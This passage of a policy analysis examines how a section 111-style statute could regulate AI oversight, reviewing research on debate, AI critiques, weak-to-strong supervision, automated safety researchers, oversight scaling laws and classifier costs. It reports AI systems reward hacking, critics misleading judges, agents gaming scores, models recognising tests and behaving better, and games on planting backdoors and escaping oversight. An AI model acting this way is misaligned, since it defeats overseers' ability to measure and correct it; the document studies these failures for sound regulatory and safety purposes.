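All of these proposals have uncertain prospects. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of new laws hard to predict (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues suggest that the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

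### What a statute would have to specify

An agency could not safely base an oversight standard on a general law about commerce or consumer protection. How every leading AI company must supervise its models is the kind of major question that requires clear authorisation from Congress under *West Virginia v. EPA*. An explicit statute would solve most but not all of this problem. If the agency based a limit on developers moving work from their most capable models to simpler ones that people can check, developers would compare this to the generation shifting in that case. Congress should therefore say whether the "system" includes restrictions on what a model may do.

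Congress could also soften the effect of *Loper Bright* by copying the word "determines" from section 111, which leaves the technical judgment to the agency.

The statute would need to settle at least the following:

1. **Coverage.** It should cover internal use as well as released models. The agency should be able to lower the computing threshold as well as raise it. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases, so a dangerous model that needed less computation to train could fall outside the law.
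2. **The required proof.** Congress should say whether a method can qualify before any developer uses it commercially. A single sentence could avoid a repeat of the dispute over "has been".
3. **The factors to weigh.** These should include cost, false alarms and any loss of privacy when reviewers read users' data.
4. **The form of the standard.** The agency should use numerical limits where it can, and required procedures elsewhere, with a way for developers to prove that an alternative works as well.
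5. **Access and secrecy.** Testers need access to developers' own models. *Portland Cement* requires an agency to disclose the data behind a limit, but a developer that sees the planted flaws in advance can train for them. The agency could publish its methods and past test items while keeping future ones secret.
6. **Lead time.** Developers need time to install a method, and the agency needs to say what happens to models already in use.
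7. **State law.** The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan proposed in November to keep state laws that protect the public more strongly, though she had not yet published the new text.
8. **Review.** Eight years is far too long, since several generations of models could appear between reviews.

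A yearly review, as in the FRONTIER Act, is a sensible starting point, but a short deadline will not be enough. An agency may miss it, as EPA did with its turbine limits, and a new AI limit written on section 111's two-year rulemaking timetable could be out of date by the time it took effect. Congress could put the test procedure in a formal rule and let the agency update the test items and recalculate the limit using a published formula. It could also let researchers apply for a stricter limit when a better method appears, as section 111 lets governors do.

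Frequent revision may also force a developer to replace a method it installed only a year earlier, which will be harder for smaller companies than for large ones. A numerical limit reduces this problem because a developer can keep its existing method as long as it still meets the limit.

### Other ways to regulate

#### Private standards

Outside experts and engineers from AI companies could write the standards. They know the technology better than most officials and can revise a document without the long procedure required for federal rules. SB 813 draws on some of this expertise by requiring California's agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Congress could also ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidance, as the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would do for the secure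 use of AI agents.

Private standards work well when companies benefit from sharing one, as when their products must work together. Costly oversight is harder to standardize this way because companies that would have to pay for a method have a reason to keep it out of the standard. If the standard needs their agreement, it may go no further than the least willing company will accept. Private standards are better suited to defining how to measure oversight than to deciding how much of it a developer must provide.

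#### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government sets a goal and licenses private verifiers, which compete to check whether companies meet it. The FRONTIER Act would create such a market for the largest AI developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this approach uses private specialists' expertise and greater capacity, while the Commerce Department still sets the licensing criteria and can intervene in emergencies. Verifiers can also adopt a new test without waiting for a federal rule.

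Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Very few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. To address this, the Act sets conflict-of-interest rules and requires Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers are independent. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. SB 813 lets developers pay verifiers at market rates but bars payments that depend on the result.

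The threat of losing a licence does little to discipline verifiers if failures are rare, because a careless one could operate for years before one of its approvals went wrong. Planted flaws would allow a faster check. If several verifiers tested the same model and one found far fewer flaws than the others, the government could act without waiting for an accident. A regulatory market and a section 111-style standard could therefore work together, with the government setting the minimum performance and verifiers measuring it.

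#### Incentives before mandates

The most serious objection to a section 111-style law for AI is that it requires a control that already works. When EPA issued its 1971 limits, power plants already had a few working scrubbers. If no oversight method has been proven on models more capable than their overseers, a mandate would either fail the test of adequate demonstration or force companies to spend money on something that may not work. On this view, the government should first give developers reasons to invent better methods.

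One option is to make the operators and developers of AI systems pay for the harm those systems cause. Crowell & Moring describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents involved in hacking. Liability does not require a regulator to know which method is best. But it works poorly when the victim cannot trace the harm to a particular model or when the damage is more than the company can pay, and a catastrophe could involve both problems.

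Lawsuits can also turn a proven but uncommon safeguard into a duty. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. The duty of care that the Senate negotiators want for AI companies could have a similar effect on oversight. But a court acts after the damage is done, and a jury's verdict on one company's conduct gives other companies less guidance than a published limit would.

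Governments can also pay for research, offer prizes or give tax credits. The history of scrubbers supports doing this early but suggests that it will not be enough without legal limits. An AI developer with no duty to improve oversight may ignore a good method even if public money helped create it.

Congress could fund trials now and authorize an agency to set a limit for a particular kind of work once a method for that work meets the statutory test. Because a successful trial could lead to a limit, developers would have the same reason to avoid trials that power companies had with scrubbers. The guarantee of access for independent testers would therefore have to come first.

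## What experiments on AI oversight would prove under the courts' tests

Researchers have already tested the main oversight methods, and a regulator drafting a standard would begin with their results. The D.C. Circuit's decisions on cement, acid and lime plants suggest most of what the regulator should ask about each trial:

- Did the method run at full scale, as a developer would use it, or only as a prototype?
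- Do the test tasks represent the work AI systems do in practice, including the hardest work they do regularly?
- Did anyone test the method on a model that was trying to mislead its overseers?
- Can outsiders see the data and repeat the trial?

An AI regulator would have to consider whether an AI system might deceive its overseers, which the court had no reason to consider in those cases because kilns do not try to evade pollution controls.

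### Debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. Each question was about a science-fiction story and offered one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both could read and quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. The judge read the arguments but not the story. For comparison, some judges got no help, and others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

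| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so AI judges that saw only the questions did no better than chance. Human judges aided by debate came close to the 89 percent or more that the researchers expected of people who could read the story. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging for a regulator who expects models to become more persuasive.

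The judges in the reading test could not see the story, whereas a person checking AI-written code can open the code but may not understand it. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage weakens once judges can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. They add that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found smaller gains when it extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic. In *Essex*, the D.C. Circuit gave little weight to good readings from an acid plant running at about half capacity. The reading test has a similar weakness because its good result came under conditions different from those a rule would cover.

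Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in their trial. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, acting as judge, decided whether the solution was right. They compared this debate with a setup in which a single adviser defended its own solution. The last column shows how much debate changed the judge's score, which weights its performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

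| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

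Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the two pairings that failed to improve. With two failures in five, a uniform limit would be hard to defend under *National Lime*. But EPA lost that case partly because it had not examined why some kilns failed, and Elasky and colleagues did examine why some pairings failed. A regulator could require debate-level performance only where a developer has a critic that passes this test. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this condition is thin. They tested only five pairings, and the three successes involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain the difference.

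#### Human judges on unfamiliar subjects

Debate helped people much less in the newest large trial with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked a total of 507 people in five experiments to judge claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

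Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. The improvement from debate is probably real, but 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. If about a hundred people took part in that experiment, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 percent. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their own statistical test does not support that claim.

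In the same study, debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the drop could be due to chance.

An earlier study suggests the opposite about who should judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. But AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 percent with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves. The two studies used different questions, models and instructions, so each result could hold in its own setting. Applying a result from one kind of judge to the other, as EPA did from one kind of boiler to another in *Lignite*, would require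 evidence about what makes a person or a model a good judge of debates, which nobody has yet.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied debate on subjective questions. These have no agreed answer, so researchers cannot calculate a judge's accuracy, and a regulator could not derive a numerical limit from such a trial.

#### Debate during training

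In all these trials, the models kept the abilities they started with. Developers would also want to use debate during training, when a model adjusts its behaviour to win a judge's approval. The model could then learn to win approval without doing the task properly, a problem called reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller, weaker model judged the solutions. The judge saw only the solution in one version of the experiment, and in a second it also saw a critique from another copy of the trained model. That copy earned more reward the less the judge approved of the solution. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct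 answers directly.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45 percent. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell without a critic as training continued and the solver learned tricks, such as adding comments that imitated the judge. A developer working on problems without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

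The critic also needed limits. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained in debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by other researchers in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. A rule that merely required developers to "use debate" could therefore produce good or bad oversight depending on details such as a word limit, which is a practical reason to regulate the result instead.

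By the standards of the pollution cases, this experiment is equivalent to a serious pilot plant. The researchers trained a capable model with a realistic process, but only on one kind of problem, with answers a computer can check.

### AI-written critiques

Elasky and colleagues tested a version of their debate setup without the later rounds, leaving only a solution and one critique. They found that the single critique kept almost all of the benefit. Their results on debate are therefore also evidence for AI-written critiques, at least on programming and logic problems.

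Earlier experiments, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, found that such critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and in code written by models, though the critics sometimes invented problems. People can also benefit from an assistant they cannot fully trust. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants using an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the participants alone.

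A critic must also convince the judge that the flaws it finds are real. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic in two ways, using the correct answers each time. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge. A test that counts the flaws the critic notices would therefore overstate how many the whole system catches. In preliminary trials, they also found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so the critic may have to train alongside the model it criticises.

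Critiques have the most direct path to a standard because they fit into work people already do. Programmers review each other's code, and a second model can add comments to that review. The published trials still leave a large gap between programming-contest problems, which fit on a page and come with tests that settle whether a solution is right, and commercial software, which can run to millions of lines and whose faults may take months to appear. *National Lime* requires evidence about such differences. Trials in which real reviewers check large programs, and researchers count the flaws they miss, would supply much of it.

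### Weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision assumes that a capable model may already be able to do a task well and need only a rough indication of what people want. Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2023, training a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measuring whether it outperformed the weaker model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), when a GPT-2-level model supervised a GPT-4-level model, the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance difference between them.

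Researchers call the measure "performance gap recovered":

*gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)*

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the best possible score is 90 and the student reaches 67, the student has recovered 7 points of the 30-point gap, or 0.23. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that later work has usually not closed the whole gap.

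In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a much higher figure. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved predicting which of two chat answers people would prefer, and their best result was 0.23. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The student model had four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the teacher had half a billion, both tiny by current standards.

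The best method carried over to mathematics with a score of 0.94 and to coding with 0.47, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The agents also tried to game the score. One ignored the teacher on mathematics problems and picked the most common answer, because it was usually right. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

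The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This is the closest published work to a full-scale test of weak-to-strong supervision, and the gain was only half a point, which was within the range of chance. According to Anthropic's summary, they tried the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical account, they tried a different one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. So the 0.97 method may never have had a full-scale trial. The researchers suspect that they applied the method poorly and do not consider the failure fundamental. They may be right, but a regulator could not rely on that explanation to call the method demonstrated at full scale.

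In *Lignite*, EPA's understanding of how catalytic reduction works helped it argue that the system would suit many kinds of boiler. Researchers do not yet have a comparable understanding of why a student outperforms its weak teacher. Some credit the student's greater capacity, while others credit a training process that stops before the student has copied all the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* questions whether the student needs any such advantage. Until researchers agree on the cause, they will have trouble predicting when the effect will fail.

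### AI agents that look for safer training methods

Four months later, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the same approach to problems that developers already face. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covers ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing their findings.

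Chen and colleagues report that the best method for each problem closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. All ten winning methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Hidden tests and tests on larger models are what one would want under *National Lime*, since they show whether a result holds outside the conditions that produced it.

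The comparison with human experts is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers contributed ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two results as directly comparable.

The methods may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores fell after training in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the researchers' check for lost ability because, with 200 test items, it could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A regulator would want a larger test.

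In a final trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. The trial was close to full scale, but the agents had chosen their data to improve scores on the same kind of audit, and the audit covered only ten known problems.

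The legal significance of this work is indirect. Chen and colleagues contrast their task with scalable oversight because they chose problems that existing tests can measure. Their agents are better seen as a quick way to discover controls than as a control that a standard could require.

They did rely on oversight to run the experiment. One AI monitor approved each method before training, and another looked for cheating afterwards. Of 1,601 methods, the researchers confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The 2.4 percent includes only cheating that the monitors caught. Nobody planted examples of cheating to measure how much the monitors missed, and the researchers say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

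### Models that try to mislead

In almost every debate, one model argues for a false answer, so both Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did test judges against attempts to mislead them. But the researchers assigned the model that side, and it faced an opponent whose job was to expose the attempt. A model pursuing its own aim might cooperate with the other debater or save its effort for the few cases it cared about.

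Kenton and colleagues went a little further by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overcame the instruction because solving the problems correctly earned more reward. The solver also deceived poorly at first, sometimes writing that it was supposed to answer incorrectly. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave testing models that have learned to deceive for later work.

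Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic figures in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They rated each model's skill on both sides with the Elo system used in chess, then related those ratings to the model's general ability. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

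They used the ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the most capable model was 400 points above the first trusted overseer. In their scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80 percent of the time would all succeed only 51 percent of the time.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
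|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. The other three figures are very low. All four are projections for a chain of overseers, not observed success rates. The researchers fitted lines to the results of single games and calculated what would follow if the lines held. A regulator would have to show that this forecasting method is reliable, as *International Harvester* required of EPA. The games are also much simpler than real work, and Engels and colleagues note that many of the planted faults would be obvious to a person.

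The results are more useful for comparing methods. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not become much harder to judge. In the code game, greater capability helped attackers more than defenders, mainly because more capable attackers produced more faults that worked. They were no better at hiding a working fault. A regulator might reasonably prefer methods in which progress helps the overseer more than the model it oversees.

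The models in this study were also instructed to deceive. Engels and colleagues say that training models to deceive would be more realistic, but that they could not do so across the models they studied because many were proprietary.

### What a perfect record would prove

Suppose that oversight works in every trial. The number of trials still limits what a regulator can conclude. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

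*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators set numerical safety limits for other dangerous technologies, such as fewer than one death per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft. Showing that AI oversight meets a similar limit would require hundreds of thousands of trials without a failure, though an hour of flight is not equivalent to a piece of AI work.

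No method in this section has a perfect record. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges chose the wrong answer 12 percent of the time even with debate. This error rate does not rule out a standard, since the test under section 111 is whether a system is reasonably reliable, and *National Lime* does not require 95 percent certainty. A regulator could accept a substantial error rate for ordinary software faults, but it could not use the same evidence to claim that oversight would almost never miss a catastrophic one.

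The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent real use. Both assumptions may be false for AI.

Trials are not independent if the same weakness can cause many failures. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, but those decisions concerned 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, and a judge that misunderstands a topic may get every question about it wrong. If every decision had been right, counting each one as a separate trial would put the failure rate below 0.004 percent, while counting each topic as one trial would raise that bound to about 26 percent. The proper figure lies between the two, and finding it requires evidence about how strongly the errors are correlated. Chen and colleagues sensibly count questions generated from one template as a single underlying scenario.

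Representativeness is harder to repair. Suppose a share *u* of real work is unlike anything in the test, and oversight could fail on all of it. The bound becomes:

*highest overall failure rate ≈ (1 − u) × 3/n + u*

With 30,000 clean trials and *u* = 1 percent, the result is about 1.01 percent, of which the trials contribute only 0.01 percentage points. Running another million trials of the same kind would barely change the result, but a few hundred on the missing 1 percent of work could change it a lot.

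A formal guarantee may not avoid the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method for overseeing AI agents during use and claims such guarantees, partly through conformal techniques. These techniques calculate an error limit from a sample of past cases and usually assume that new cases will resemble the sample. A regulator would have to ask whether that assumption holds when the agent changes or takes on different work.

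### Results that expire

A result on AI oversight belongs to the models in the trial, and developers replace those within months.

The experiments show how quickly this can happen. Kenton and colleagues' study appeared in August 2026 and used a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Elasky and colleagues had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro three months earlier. In Elasky and colleagues' trial, the benefit of debate depended on how much better the critic was than the judge, and a new version of either model could change that gap. Earlier research they cite found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Which effect is larger may differ from one generation of models to the next.

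Some oversight relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Regulators who had based a standard on tests with earlier models might have overestimated how easy Astra's reasoning was to monitor.

The law can, however, require a new test for each model. Air pollution law already requires individual plants to show that they comply, so a retesting rule would not be a radical departure. The test could also be quick. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before a developer relies on a critic, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what it is told. A regulator could make its approval of an oversight method expire when a developer changes the critic, the judge, or the model they oversee.

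Retesting shows when a method has stopped working, but it doesn't provide a replacement. If no known method meets the limit on the new model, the limit is no longer achievable, and section 111 would not support it. The regulator would then have to relax the limit just when oversight had become weaker. A statute could prevent this by letting the agency restrict the new model to tasks on which oversight still meets the limit.

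### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise when it is being tested without anybody intending it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did.

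If a model recognises some tests and behaves well in them, its measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose it recognises 60 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but would misbehave in 5 percent of real cases. The tests will show a failure rate of only 2 percent, and more trials of the same kind will measure that figure more precisely without correcting it. If the model recognises 90 percent of tests, only about 30 of 300 trials show how it would behave in real cases. A clean record in all 300 then puts the upper bound on its real failure rate at about 10 percent instead of 1.

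Planted flaws avoid part of this problem, because they are in the work regardless of what the model that wrote the rest believes. An AI reviewer might still check more carefully when it recognises the test, as a person might during an inspection.

Retesting every new model does not help if each one recognises the retest. Regulators could use unannounced tests based on ordinary work, and compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. They could also measure how often models recognise tests, and trust the results less if that rate rises. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues similarly rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being tested. These measures reduce the uncertainty, but nobody can yet rule out that a model recognised a test without showing any sign of it.

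### Who can check the results

The decision in *Portland Cement* depended on a mistake that an outside engineer found once he had the test data. Several of the oversight studies would allow the same kind of check. Carro and colleagues have published their data and code, Wen and colleagues their code and datasets, and Chen and colleagues their code and benchmarks.

Outsiders can't repeat the trials closest to full scale. Kenton and colleagues used their company's own mathematics problems and training algorithm. Anthropic ran the tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 inside its own systems. Outsiders can repeat the small-model parts of the two Anthropic studies on models anyone can download, but a regulator needs to know whether the results hold for the large ones.

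The companies also have an interest in the outcome, much as equipment vendors did in the pollution cases. These researchers have reported many results unfavorable to their methods, including the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4. That is a reason to take their work seriously, but independent testers would still need access. They would need to run the developer's actual model, see enough of its training to repeat an experiment, and, for some questions, train a copy to deceive. Developers could provide this access under supervision without publishing the model.

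Developers may have better evidence from private use of AI-written critiques. If so, a regulator would have to obtain that evidence and make enough of it public to support a rule.

### The evidence for each method

A limit for AI review of short programs would be the easiest to defend on the published record, because several pairings of models improved and testers can check the answers. Defending it would still require extrapolating from benchmark problems to commercial work. Even under the D.C. Circuit's broader reading, prototype results like these need support from other evidence, and there is little evidence from full-scale operation of AI oversight.

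| Method | What trials have shown | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with human judges | Large gains when the judge cannot see the evidence; a modest gain on unfamiliar science | Strong results on real work, with judges who can see the evidence |
| Debate with weaker AI judges | Large gains in three of five pairings on code and logic | Consistent gains across models; evidence on work without checkable answers |
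| Debate during training | Less reward hacking, and accuracy that stays near its peak, in a capable model | Tasks other than mathematics; outside replication; models that have learned to deceive |
| AI-written critiques | Most of debate's benefit from one critique; help for people checking summaries and code | Missed flaws and false alarms measured on large commercial programs |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Almost the whole gap recovered on small models | A clear gain at production scale; an agreed explanation; any test against deception |
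| Chains of overseers | Estimates of how success changes as the ability gap grows | Observed results from a working chain; realistic tasks |
| AI agents that search for safer training | Improvement on ten known problems, including on hidden tests | Problems that nobody can yet measure; a count of the cheating that monitors missed |

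## What AI oversight costs, and what a cost finding would need

An AI regulator under a law copied from section 111 would have to consider what an oversight method costs as well as whether it works. Oversight uses extra computation during training and while customers use the model. It also takes experts' time, can delay a release, and may make the model refuse reasonable requests or perform worse on some tasks.

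### A safeguard with published costs

Anthropic has measured some of these costs for its constitutional classifiers, AI filters that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Their cost is only a rough guide to the cost of oversight, because they guard against misuse by users and do not check whether Claude has aims of its own. But Anthropic measured that cost on live product traffic, while most of the evidence on oversight comes from experiments.

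*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifier system added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say the extra computation and refusals made the system less practical to deploy, and describe how they reduced both.

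| Version | How it works | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | Separate filters read the request and the answer | 23.7% on top of running the model |
| Second | One larger filter reads the answer together with the request | About 50% more than the first |
| Third | A small filter screens everything and passes about a tenth to a larger one | 5.4 times less than the second |
| Fourth | A simple test of the model's own internal calculations does the first screening | Over 40 times less than the second |

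The third version saves money because the small filter costs about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large filter costs 1 unit per conversation, running the small filter on every conversation and the large one on 10 percent of them costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per conversation. The fourth version saves more because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the fourth version's overhead at roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.

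The fourth version of the filter flagged only 0.05 percent of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by running the filter in the background without blocking anything, so the figure does not show how users would react to refusals.

The cost of the classifiers fell by a factor of more than 20 in about a year, whereas the capital cost of a scrubber took about two decades to halve. A regulator that had rejected the classifiers as too expensive in early 2025 would soon have been wrong. Whether oversight will become cheaper in the same way is less clear. Even if a model's internal calculations can reveal that a conversation is about weapons, they may not reveal a flaw that the model itself has failed to detect.

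### Computation, staff, delay and lost ability

Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A 1 percent overhead on that would be about $24 million, and a 23.7 percent overhead would be about $560 million. But the outlet estimates that at least another $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. The classifier figures do not cover oversight of training or of AI agents working inside the company, which would add to that larger sum.

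Oversight can also cost more than its computing bill. Anthropic says customers want more computing capacity than it has. Its revenue for the half-year was $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If oversight took capacity from paying customers, the company could lose several dollars of revenue for each dollar of computation. The loss could be smaller than the $7 average, because Anthropic would presumably drop its least profitable work first.

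Oversight also takes staff time. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the fourth version of the classifiers, a little less than one person's working year. Routine oversight could take far more time if experts have to read what an AI reviewer flags. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects. That is about 2 percent of its staff, which the blogger thezvi puts at about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The cost includes the reassigned employees' salaries and the product improvements that the senior technical staff among them would otherwise be making.

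Anthropic has also postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The delay is not entirely a cost of oversight, because Anthropic is also using the time to protect its models from theft, and smaller research projects are continuing. Outsiders can't verify the delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one.

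A model's lost ability is harder to price. In the trials where AI agents searched for safer training methods, models' scores for following detailed instructions fell by up to 12 points. A regulator would need to know how much less customers would pay for a model with lower scores, and whether more training could restore the lost ability.

### The cost of catching a flaw

All figures in this example are invented. A developer sells an AI coding service that handles 10 million code changes a year, of which 1 percent contain a serious flaw. It has $400 million in revenue and $300 million in operating costs. A regulator is considering AI-written critiques that flag 80 percent of the flawed changes and wrongly flag 5 percent of the sound ones. Engineers check each flagged change and confirm 90 percent of the real flaws among them.

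| Item (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI critiques | 10 million × $0.50 | $5.0 million |
| Engineers' checks | 575,000 flagged changes × $15 | $8.6 million |
| Yearly testing and audit | Fixed | $4.4 million |
| Total cost | | $18.0 million |
| Serious flaws caught | 100,000 × 80% × 90% | 72,000 |
| Cost per serious flaw caught | $18.0 million ÷ 72,000 | $250 |
| Share of operating cost | $18.0 million ÷ $300 million | 6% |
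| Price increase if users pay it all | $18.0 million ÷ $400 million | 4.5% |

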